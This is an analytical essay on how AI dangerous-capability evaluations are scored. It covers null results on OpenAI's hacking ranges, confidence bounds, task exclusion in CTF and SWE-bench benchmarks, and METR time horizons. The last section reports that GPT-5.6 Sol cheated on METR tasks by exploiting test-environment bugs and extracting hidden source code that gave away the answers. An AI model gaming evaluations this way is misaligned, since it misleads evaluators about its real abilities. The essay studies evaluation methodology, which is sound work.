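In both scenarios the model had standard hacking tools and a harness for running commands. OpenAI varied how much else it received.

| Condition | What the model received | Online retailer | Privilege escalation | Main measure |
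| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | The goal and an access key | 0 of 30 | 0 of 16 | pass@12 |
| With hints | Also a rough plan | 0 of 30 | 0 of 16 | pass@12 |
| With solver code | Partial code for the solution | Solved with "reasonably high accuracy" | Solved with "high accuracy" | pass@1 |

The table covers o3 and o4-mini, with 30 or 16 attempts per model in each condition. OpenAI also ran helpful-only versions and versions that could browse the web. None of them solved either scenario unaided or with hints, nor did the older models GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini.

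Only the solver-code condition showed a difference in full success between the new models and the old ones. On the retailer network, the older models struggled even with the code and did not always read it correctly. On the easier network, o1 and o3-mini also succeeded with the code. A team that ran only the unaided condition would have recorded zero for all five models and seen no progress.

### Where the attempts stopped

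OpenAI also recorded which milestones each attempt reached. On the retailer network without help, the models found the software-building server and the website but rarely got further. With hints they did much better, because the plan named the relevant machines and the rough order to approach them. They then got stuck trying to run commands on the web server, and o3 and o4-mini got past that point when given the solver code.

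On the easier network, o4-mini reached every milestone without help but did not carry out the final exploit properly. Reporting only a score of zero would not distinguish this result from that of a model that never left the first machine.

The milestones measure progress only roughly, because OpenAI left out some necessary steps that its software could not reliably detect, and because a model can reach a milestone by luck. When OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent on the same two scenarios in July 2025, the agent found the website's username more often than other models did. OpenAI thought the agent had probably guessed the username by brute force, without breaking into the server that held it.

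### From zero successes to "not High"

Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for cyber ability if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably defended target. OpenAI reasoned that o3 and o4-mini did not pose "a high autonomous operations risk" because neither could solve a range scenario without solver code. It also judged their scores on professional-level hacking puzzles insufficient for a High rating, and rated both models below the threshold.

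The unaided condition suits the part of the threshold about automation, since a model that needs a person to supply the plan has not automated the attack. The setup otherwise made the task easier, because the model began inside the network with a working access key and nobody was defending it. Failure here is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability than failure to break into a defended company from outside would be.

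Failure with help, though, is stronger evidence for ruling out a danger than failure without help. Both models also failed with hints, so OpenAI could have drawn the same conclusion from either the unaided or the hinted results, but only by setting aside the results with solver code.

Somebody who already knew the answer wrote the partial solution code for that particular network, and a real intruder would have nothing like it on arrival. That is a good reason to set aside the runs that used it. But the step that stopped the models was exploiting a documented flaw in open-source shop software. Attackers can take their time studying such software, write an exploit once and reuse it against every shop that runs the same version. A model that could do the rest of the work at each shop would remove a bottleneck, even though a person had written the hardest part.

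The solver-code runs don't show that o3 could do this, since the code may also have helped with other steps. A fourth condition, giving the model an exploit for the shop software but no plan or other code, would have tested it directly. OpenAI's "not High" rating was probably right for fully automated attacks, but it was less well supported for attacks in which a skilled person prepares the tools.

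### What zero successes can show

The usual way to put an upper limit on a model's success rate p after n independent failures is to find the value at which such a run of failures would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The measured pass@12 was 0% on both networks. At 95% one-sided confidence, however, the 30 failures on the retailer network are compatible with a success rate of up to 9.5% per attempt, and a model with that rate would solve the scenario at least once in 12 tries about 70% of the time. For the 16 failures on the easier network, the limit is 17% and the corresponding pass@12 is 89%.

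OpenAI calculated its confidence intervals for pass@1 by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts, and warned that this method gives intervals that are too narrow when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If every attempt fails, every resample contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

If hints never make a model worse, the 30 failures with hints also count as evidence about its unaided ability. The combined 60 failures would lower the limit to 4.9% per attempt and 45% for pass@12. OpenAI would have needed 342 consecutive failures to get the limit on pass@12 below 10%.

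ChatGPT agent failed all 16 unaided attempts at the easier scenario in July 2025. A month later, OpenAI ran 30 attempts for the GPT-5 system card, and the agent succeeded once. OpenAI attributed the difference to the larger number of attempts. A model that succeeds one time in 30 will fail 16 times in a row in 58% of such tests, so the first result was unsurprising. But that single success raised the estimate of pass@12 from 0% to 40%. In the same tests, gpt-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, succeeded twice, which puts its pass@12 at 65%.

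### How much a null result should change anyone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, opposes the view that safety tests are close to worthless, and works out which conclusions a clean result supports. The method compares two hypotheses, that the model is dangerous and that it is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial brings out the harmful behaviour if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the same chance if it is acceptable. After n independent trials without a success, the odds that the model is dangerous should be multiplied by

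[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

The number of trials only partly determines how informative a clean result is. A clean result means little if even a dangerous model would rarely succeed, and nothing if dangerous and safe models would succeed equally often. In one of Kaur's examples, a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would give no harmful answers in a 520-prompt test 59% of the time.

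Setting q₀ to zero is reasonable for a hacking range because a model without the ability is very unlikely to solve the scenario by accident. The interpretation of OpenAI's results under the formula then depends heavily on how often a dangerous model would succeed.

| Success rate of a dangerous model, per attempt | 30 failures divide the odds of danger by | 16 failures divide them by |
| --- | --- | --- |
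| 50% | About a billion | About 65,000 |
| 10% | 24 | 5.4 |
| 3.3% (one in 30) | 2.8 | 1.7 |

The right factor depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In one of Kaur's examples, a regulator considers releasing a dangerous model a hundred times worse than a needless delay, and initially thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. That regulator should want the odds of danger divided by at least 100. Thirty failures are enough only if a dangerous model would succeed on at least 14% of its attempts, and 16 failures only if it would succeed on at least 25%.

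To know q₁, testers need to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the ability, which Kaur calls a positive control. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often the test detects the ability in them. OpenAI could not have had a positive control for its simulated network in April 2025, because no model had yet solved either scenario unaided.

The solver-code runs showed that the goal was reachable through OpenAI's harness, which rules out a broken server as the reason for the zeros, but they didn't show that a model able to plan the attack itself would have had enough room to do so. This became a practical concern in August 2025, when the larger gpt-5-thinking solved nothing unaided while gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the easier scenario twice. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the larger model's runs were typically shorter, in which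 case its zero partly reflects how early it stopped.

Kaur's formula also assumes independent trials, and repeated attempts at the same two networks are not independent evidence about networks in general. Kaur gives a rough correction for trials that come in related groups, dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average group size and ρ is the correlation within a group. If we assume a modest correlation of 0.1, the 46 unaided attempts provide about as much information as 14 attempts at 14 different networks.

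A success is much easier to interpret. One reproduced success proves that a model can do the task, as long as the testers have ruled out a grading error.

### Puzzles: up to twelve tries each

The same system card uses other denominators for o3 and o4-mini's results on more than 100 public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into or decodes something to recover a hidden string of text. OpenAI gave the models no web access because people post solutions online. It ran 16 attempts at each puzzle and reported pass@12.

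| Puzzle level | o3, pass@12 | o4-mini, pass@12 | Range of single-attempt rates that fit o3's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High school | 89% | 80% | 17% to 89% |
| College | 68% | 55% | 9% to 68% |
| Professional | 59% | 41% | 7% to 59% |

The last column gives the range of possible first-try success rates, calculated from the results of repeated tries. The low end applies if o3 had the same chance on every puzzle at that level, and the high end applies if it always solved some puzzles and never solved the others. A reader can conclude only that o3's chance of solving a professional-level puzzle on the first try was between 7% and 59%.

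OpenAI recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts", where a rollout is an attempt. If this means the best 12 of the 16 attempts, a puzzle solved only once gets full credit, so the measure is pass@16. The standard pass@12 estimator would give that puzzle 75%.

OpenAI considered 59% too low for High, but its account of the puzzles doesn't give the score that would have been enough. Reporting pass@12 was at least cautious, since a single-attempt rate would have made both models look weaker.

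### Pattern Labs: attempts that succeeded and challenges solved

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested the models on its own challenges and reported both average success rates and the number of challenges solved. o3's average success rate was 51% on challenges about evading detection, and 29% each on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. It solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

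The counts add up to 23 of 36, or 64%, which is higher than any of the three averages. This is probably because an average covers every attempt, whereas a challenge counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The averages are by type and the counts by difficulty, so readers can't work out how reliable o3 was on the medium challenges, for example. o4-mini also solved 23 of the 36, but with a different mix (14 easy and 9 medium).

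The share of scenarios solved and the average success rate can differ widely. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5, a later model, solved 7 of Irregular's 11 long attack scenarios (64%), with an average success rate of 26%. GPT-5.4 solved 5 (45%), with an average of 9%. GPT-5.5 therefore solved 1.4 times as many scenarios as its predecessor, but its average success rate, which is the better guide to what a success costs, was almost three times as high.

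According to OpenAI's summary, the models' inability to solve the hard challenges was one reason Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. Irregular's own account also describes behavior that success rates don't capture. The models sometimes compiled a target's source code to build a practice copy, but they also sometimes found a key piece of information and then ignored it.

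These observations matter because 0 of 4 is very weak evidence. If the four challenges were a random sample of hard ones, the result would be compatible with a model that could solve 53% of them. In August 2025, GPT-5 had solved 8 of 14 medium challenges and 0 of 4 hard ones. By November, after the set had grown, OpenAI reported 11 of 17 and 1 of 6 for the same model.

### What later system cards did with the tests

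OpenAI changed the range in almost every card that followed. For GPT-5, it went from two scenarios to five, scored the hinted condition at pass@1, and dropped solver code because it made the task too easy. In November 2025, it switched to a pass or fail for each scenario over 16 attempts, with one success enough for a pass, according to a later card.

| Models and date of card | Privilege escalation | Online retailer | Cyber rating |
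| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | Not High |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | Not High |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, August 2025 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Not High |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Pass | Pass | Not High |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Pass | Pass | Treated as High |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Pass | Pass | High |

In April 2025, OpenAI gave failure on both scenarios as a reason for the lower rating. gpt-5-thinking-mini later solved the easier scenario and became the first model to solve the retailer scenario with hints. OpenAI responded that the easier scenario needed little depth of skill and that the others still required considerable help. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed both, OpenAI noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and less clutter than a real one, and called excellent results "necessary but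 not sufficient" for a High rating.

That position is sound, and the objections to the range are fair. But under this rule a failure supports the lower rating while a pass is inconclusive, so the quality of the failures matters a great deal. OpenAI's rating changed only with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to pass its thresholds on the range, the puzzles and CVE-Bench together. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High because the company could no longer rule High out, and does not claim to have shown that the model reached it. This is a better way to assign the burden of proof than in April 2025, when OpenAI dismissed the risk on the basis of 30 failures.

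The pass rule has its own weakness, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will pass a given scenario 56% of the time. GPT-5.4 passed 11 of 15 scenarios and the older GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12, a difference that chance could easily explain. OpenAI also gives GPT-5.2-thinking a combined pass rate of 47%, or 7 of 15, but that denominator includes four scenarios with no result for the model. Over the 11 scenarios with results, its rate was 64%, still below that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which passed 9 of the same 11.

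For CVE-Bench, the set of web flaws, OpenAI used pass@1, because an attacker working at scale needs to succeed consistently, and repeated failures may set off alarms. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and fell short of the consistency OpenAI required for High, while GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and met it. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two scores differed by about three successful attempts.

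The puzzles went out of date first. OpenAI replaced some of them in July 2025, reported only professional-level results from November, and found the professional set saturated by GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI assembled 63 harder puzzles that GPT-5.3-Codex had rarely solved. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on them, which isn't comparable to o3's 59% because the puzzles were different.

GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 range scenarios, and the list of cyber evaluations for GPT-5.6 does not include the range. By then OpenAI wanted to know whether a model had reached Critical, the level above High, so it had Sol look for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working exploit of critical severity, which OpenAI took as evidence that it was below the threshold. GPT-5.5 had failed the same kind of test, so this null result also lacked a positive control.

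## Removing tasks from the count: InterCode-CTF, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

Removing tasks can raise a model's success rate even if the model solves no more tasks than before. Testers usually have a sound reason for each removal, but the reason affects what the new rate means.

Dropping tasks that nobody could do, because of a dead server or a missing file, brings the rate closer to the model's real ability. A wrong answer key causes correct solutions to be scored as failures, but testers can often correct the key and keep the task. If testers drop working tasks because the model lacks the internet access they require, the rate covers only offline tasks. Dropping tasks that every model solves lowers the rate and makes differences between strong models easier to see, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones.

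### InterCode-CTF: from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. *InterCode* (2023) introduced it as a test for language models. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2024) reported that their agent solved 95% of the tasks. They compared this with the 29% reported by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the 72% for EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues built with special interactive tools.

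The three percentages each have a different denominator, and later testers used others. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) counts 76 tasks. Inspect Evals' *InterCode*, a ready-made version in a library hosted by Britain's AI Security Institute, has 78.

| Test | Tasks counted | Solved | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, original 2023 test | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Gemini 1.0, Phuong and colleagues | 81 | 24 | 30% |
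| EnIGMA, Abramovich and colleagues | 100 | 72 | 72% |
| GPT-4o with o1-preview, Turtayev and colleagues | 85 | 81 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, *Gemini 2.5* | 76 | 74 | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Inspect Evals | 78 | 73 | 94% |

Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed the model to see images, and one had an expected answer that was no longer right because a website had changed. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) dropped ten tasks because seven had dead servers, two had images and one had a missing file. They kept task 62, which sends the agent to a picoCTF server. Turtayev's team had dropped that task five months earlier as one of the twelve that needed unavailable internet resources.

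It is unclear exactly which tasks DeepMind excluded. According to Inspect Evals, the main text of DeepMind's paper mentions 19 excluded tasks, which fits the denominator of 81, but the appendix lists 26, which would leave 74. The discrepancy matters little, since 24 out of 81 is 30% and 24 out of 74 is 32%.

The removals also changed the mix of skills tested. The original set had four tasks on binary exploitation (attacking a compiled program), the skill closest to a real attack. Only one of them remained in the reduced set of 85, so the 100% that Turtayev and colleagues report for that category is one task out of one.

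GPT-4's results give a rough measure of how much shortening the task list raised the solve rate by itself. GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 tasks in 2023. When Turtayev and colleagues ran it once on their 85 tasks with a similar basic agent, it again solved 40, though not necessarily the same ones, so its rate rose from 40% to 47%.

The shorter list matters more in the comparison with EnIGMA. If the 15 dropped tasks count as failures, the newer agent's score falls from 95% to 81%, and its lead over EnIGMA shrinks from 23 percentage points to nine. The lead would be larger if EnIGMA had solved some of the dropped tasks. But Wei and colleagues list EnIGMA as having no repeated attempts, while the newer agent had five attempts at each task. These figures only weakly support the claim that a simple agent design beat a complicated one.

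By contrast, almost none of the rise from DeepMind's 29% comes from the choice of tasks. The two teams' counts have 78 tasks in common. The newer agent failed four tasks in all, so it solved at least 74 of those 78, or 95%. Gemini 1.0 solved at most 24 of them, or 31%. The remaining difference reflects both better elicitation and different models.

The figures below are all for GPT-4o on the same 85 tasks, which helps separate those two causes.

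| Set-up | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic agent | 1 | 26 (31%) |
| Basic agent | 10 | 43 (51%) |
| Improved agent | 5 | 79 (93%) |
| Improved agent, with o1-preview writing the plan | 5 | 81 (95%) |

Allowing ten attempts instead of one added 17 solved tasks. The improved agent solved 36 more tasks in five attempts than the original agent did in ten. It wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, had up to 30 turns instead of ten and could use more software. So elicitation, including retries, raised GPT-4o's score by 62 percentage points with no change to the tasks.

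Some earlier failures had more to do with the test machine than with hacking ability. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) traces many failures in the InterCode logs to missing Python packages that the agents could not install. Installing such packages in advance fixes this problem without removing tasks from the count. When Turtayev and colleagues did so, their best agent solved 81 tasks, compared with 78 without the added packages.

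Memorization is another possible cause. The team asked an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Some of the flags may be easy to guess, but the agent also sometimes produced flags belonging to other tasks, which suggests it had seen part of the set in training. Removing all nine tasks would still leave a solve rate of about 95%.

The better elicitation did change the benchmark's implications for risk. In *Gemini* (2023), Google concluded that its models could solve some entry-level challenges but struggled with longer exploration and planning. A score of 29% from a basic agent was poor evidence that an attacker with a similar model would do badly at high-school hacking puzzles, because a few weeks of engineering could raise a score that much.

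The 95% was equally poor evidence of a serious threat, because the tasks were easy. Google later tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of tasks and credited it with any task it solved at least once. It solved 74 of 76 easy tasks, all from InterCode-CTF, 11 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Pooling the three sets would give 86 of 102, or 84%, but dropping the InterCode-CTF tasks as too easy would give 12 of 26, or 46%. Google sensibly reported each level separately, and judged the model below its threshold for automating attacks. A newer test of individual attack skills was more informative, and the model solved six of its 12 hardest challenges. Google announced at the same time that the model had set off an early warning for its threshold on helping human attackers.

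### Cybench and its guided mode

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) is a harder set of 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions, covering cryptography, web security, reverse engineering, forensics, exploitation and miscellaneous puzzles. For each task, it lists how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition. These times range from two minutes to almost 25 hours.

In the ordinary, unguided mode, the model gets a description and some files and has to find the flag. In the guided mode, it first answers a series of questions about intermediate steps. For a task involving a login page protected by a one-time password, the questions cover which file contains the login details, which file contains the flaw, which operator causes it and what kind of input gets past the check. The last question is what the flag is.

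A guided run produces two scores, the share of questions answered correctly and whether the model found the flag. In the login example, GPT-4o named the wrong file for the flaw but got everything else right, so it scored four out of five on the questions and full marks on the flag. The next question included the correct file name. A guided success is therefore a conditional result, much like o3's results with hints on OpenAI's simulated network. It shows that a model can finish the task when someone else has broken it into ordered steps.

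Without guidance, the best models of 2024 solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. Reporting this 11-minute limit is useful because removing some easy tasks would change the percentage solved but not the limit.

With only 40 tasks, excluding a few can noticeably change the percentage. A model that solves 30 scores 75% out of 40, but 81% if testers leave out three that it failed. The number of attempts per task also varies widely between tests of this kind. Wei and colleagues list three in the Cybench paper, ten in a British and American government test of OpenAI's o1, and 30 in Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

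Anthropic still included Cybench among the cyber evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. Current models can probably solve most of its tasks, given that GPT-6 Astra has broken into the official release of a browser. Cybench's method of checking that tasks are solvable remains useful. Zhang and colleagues attached a working solution script to every task and had software run the scripts to confirm that each task could still be solved.

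### SWE-bench Verified: 477 tasks and valid patches

SWE-bench Verified tests programming, and OpenAI has used it to judge whether models could speed up AI research itself. Each task gives the model a description of a real problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the problem was fixed. The model writes a patch, and hidden tests check whether it works. The 500 tasks are already a selection from the original SWE-bench. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept those that seemed fair.

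For o3, OpenAI used a fixed subset of 477 tasks that it had validated on its own infrastructure. The highest score, 71%, came from a helpful-only version of the model. That score would be about 68% if the model had failed all 23 omitted tasks and about 72% if it had solved them all, so leaving them out could not have changed the estimate of o3's coding ability much.

An older OpenAI rule could affect scores more. For models before o3-mini, the company generated five patches per task and averaged over only the valid (non-empty) ones. A task counted as a failure if all five were empty. If a model produces three empty patches, one wrong patch and one correct patch, it scores 50% on that task under this rule, although its success rate over all five tries is 20%.

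OpenAI called the result pass@1, but it is closer to the success rate of a user who reruns the model until it produces a non-empty patch. Users could realistically do this, since anyone can spot an empty patch without seeing the hidden tests. The rule still hides how often the model produces nothing, a weakness that makes it cost more to use.

From o3-mini onward, OpenAI averaged over four tries per task and reported that errors made little difference to the results. The change removed an advantage the older models had, so comparing their scores with those of newer models could understate progress. But OpenAI moved to a better scaffold at the same time, which would have helped the newer models, so the net effect is unclear.

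### Passing the full set and failing the hard subset

Anthropic's 2025 system cards include a separate check on a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, with a pass mark of 50%. Anthropic listed it among the autonomy evaluations for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* places it among the tests of autonomous AI research. A score on the hardest tasks is more relevant to that purpose than one dominated by quick repairs.

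Suppose that 50 of the 500 tasks are hard. A model that solves 90% of the other 450 and 40% of the hard ones has an overall rate of

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.85

The model scores 85% on the full set but below 50% on the hard tasks. Even a model that failed all 50 hard tasks would score 81% overall.

This could happen at the scores that models have reached. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which leaves the equivalent of about 95 tasks unsolved. A model with that score could miss a 50% mark on any hard subset of up to 190 tasks if its failures were concentrated there.

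Scores on a small subset are also less precise. If the 50 hard tasks are a sample of the kind of work that matters, a score near the 50% pass mark has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A score of 46% would then be weak evidence that the model's true success rate is below 50%.

### When the tests reject correct answers

Some of the 500 tasks were flawed despite human review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they judged 82 of the 138 (59.4%) seriously flawed. In 49 tasks, the hidden tests required specific implementation details and rejected other correct solutions. For example, one required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features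 that the description had left out, and the remaining seven had other flaws.

If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so progress may have appeared to slow partly because models were approaching that maximum.

Dropping the 82 tasks would raise a score of 80.9% to about 97% if the model had solved none of them. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the reviewers considered almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes, which suggests that it had learned about the fix in training. If a model with a score of 80.9% had solved 31 of the flawed tasks, its score on the remaining 418 would be 89%.

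OpenAI's audit looked at tasks that o3 often failed, so it was likely to find tests that rejected correct solutions and unlikely to find tests that accepted incorrect ones. Removing only the flaws found this way would raise scores. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it found less evidence of memorised answers.

Flawed tests are a particular problem for a check like Anthropic's. Complicated fixes are harder to test fairly, so a hard subset probably contains more than its share of bad tasks. If 40% of the subset were impossible, a model would have to solve 83% of the rest to reach the 50% mark. Keeping every task in the denominator therefore biases a test meant to rule out danger towards calling the model safe. A company that uses the test this way should also calculate the rate without the suspect tasks.

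### Judging solvability by what models have solved

The main objection to a solvable subset is that it can inflate the success rate by leaving out hard tasks along with impossible ones. This happens when testers count a task as solvable only if some model has solved it, as in the invented hacking test.

If a model solves each of 100 sound tasks in 10% of attempts and gets five attempts at each, it will succeed in about 50 of 500 attempts, spread over about 41 tasks. If the testers then drop the 59 unsolved tasks, the success rate on the same attempts rises to 50 out of 205, or 24%. New attempts at the remaining 41 tasks would again succeed about 10% of the time. But real tasks differ in difficulty, so the remaining tasks would also tend to be easier, and new attempts would not correct for that.

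Using results from many models to judge which tasks are solvable reduces the problem. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security tasks, gave eleven agents four attempts at each. Between them, the agents solved 230 of the tasks. Dropping the other 20 would raise a score of 50% to 54% and leave the ranking unchanged, but if a twelfth agent then solved one of them, that task would have to return to the count and the other agents' scores would fall. The leaderboard avoids this by using all 250 tasks, with refusals counted as failures. Keeping the 20 unsolved tasks lowers scores only modestly, since even if all of them are impossible, an agent that solved all the others would score 92%.

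The objection is more serious for tests of dangerous capabilities than for leaderboards, because a new ability would show up first on the unsolved tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of Google's 13 hard challenges. If Google had dropped the other 12 as unsolvable, the model would have scored 100%, and a more capable successor could not have scored higher.

Selecting tasks that a model failed causes the opposite error. OpenAI chose harder puzzles for GPT-5.6, and some of GPT-5.3-Codex's failures on them were probably bad luck. The older model's score on these puzzles would therefore understate its ability and exaggerate the newer model's lead. Running the older model on them again would remove the part of that lead due to luck.

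Testers can avoid most of this by getting evidence from people that the tasks can be solved. A script like those in Cybench proves that a task has a solution even if every model fails. It doesn't prove that the task can be solved with the tools and time the model gets, so testers should run the script in the model's environment, under the same limits. They also need to repeat the check, because picoCTF tasks that worked for students later broke when servers closed.

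Testers who fix the exclusions before scoring can't drop tasks because of the result they are about to report. OpenAI's 477 tasks meet that standard across its later models, and Inspect Evals lists the tasks it leaves out by number. Inspect Evals also left Gemini 3 Pro out of its results after many attempts failed to finish, instead of publishing a rate for the 42 tasks that did finish. A list fixed in advance can still be biased if testers based it on earlier models' failures.

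Reporting the rate on both the full and reduced task sets takes little extra work. If Palisade had reported "81 of 85 working tasks, and 81 of the original 100", readers could have compared its result with EnIGMA's immediately. Sometimes the tasks themselves change, as when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, updated its suite before testing o3. Testers can then still compare models by running an older one on the new set.

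## GPT-5.6 Sol and cheating: 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR reports a model's ability as a length of time instead of a percentage. A model's "50% time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model should have a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

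### From pass rates to hours

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task while being timed. It combines the successful times using a geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n times), which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable human times for a task, for instance because too few people succeeded, it uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the share of such tasks at 29% of the suite's 228.

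The model then tries each task several times, usually six or eight, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve for how the chance of success p falls as the human time t rises:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log h − log t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. METR looks for the values of h and β that best fit the model's results. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, determines how steeply success falls off on longer tasks. Rearranging the formula gives the time horizon for any success rate p:

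time horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the part in the first brackets is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than h, by a factor that depends on β. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR, *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at just under 12 hours. The 80% horizon works out at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a tenth as long. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third.

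A time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work on its own. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. A model's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

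The human times are also conditional, because they come only from people who finished the task. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, probably because the people who failed would have needed longer, so the tasks are harder than the recorded times suggest. The estimated doubling time, which measures the speed of progress, changes by less than 10% in every variation.

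### A suite with no task over 30 hours

The curve's accuracy depends on having enough tasks near the time horizon, and METR has struggled to maintain enough of them. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counted just 14 tasks in that range.

METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It used the same method but added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the revision also made progress look faster. METR had previously estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and the essay puts the new pace at about tenfold a year.

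METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already called the new suite nearly saturated. No task in the suite takes a person more than 30 hours. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Barry's analysis shows how much a time horizon near the end of the suite can depend on a few tasks. Of the suite's 228 tasks, 34 (about 15%) are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of that drop comes from the five machine-learning research tasks in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those five tasks, and Barry thinks the high scores are genuine.

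Very easy tasks also affect the estimate, and failing them can raise it. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded in every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance would have been strictly better. Occasional failures on these tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

### Three estimates for Sol

OpenAI gave METR (2026) access to Sol and its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works) before release. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

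| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At a pace of tenfold a year, that gap equals more than 16 months of progress, and it comes entirely from scoring the same attempts differently. Only the 11.3-hour estimate falls within the range of METR's tasks. For the 270-hour estimate, the fitted curve was still above 50% at 30 hours, where the tasks end, and METR's formula extended it to nine times that length. That result supports only a claim of "more than 30 hours".

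METR does not say what share of attempts involved cheating, or how the cheating was spread across short and long tasks. Readers therefore can't reproduce the three estimates or judge how many attempts caused the difference between them. A small number could be enough, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model gets 20 attempts at one-hour tasks and 20 at 16-hour tasks. On the short tasks, it passes 16 attempts honestly and fails four. On the long tasks, it passes six honestly, fails six and cheats in eight. With only two task lengths, the curve passes exactly through both success rates.

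| Treatment of the eight cheats | Success rate on 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 5.6 hours |
| Discard | 6 of 12 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Count as successes | 14 of 20 (70%) | About 1,250 hours |

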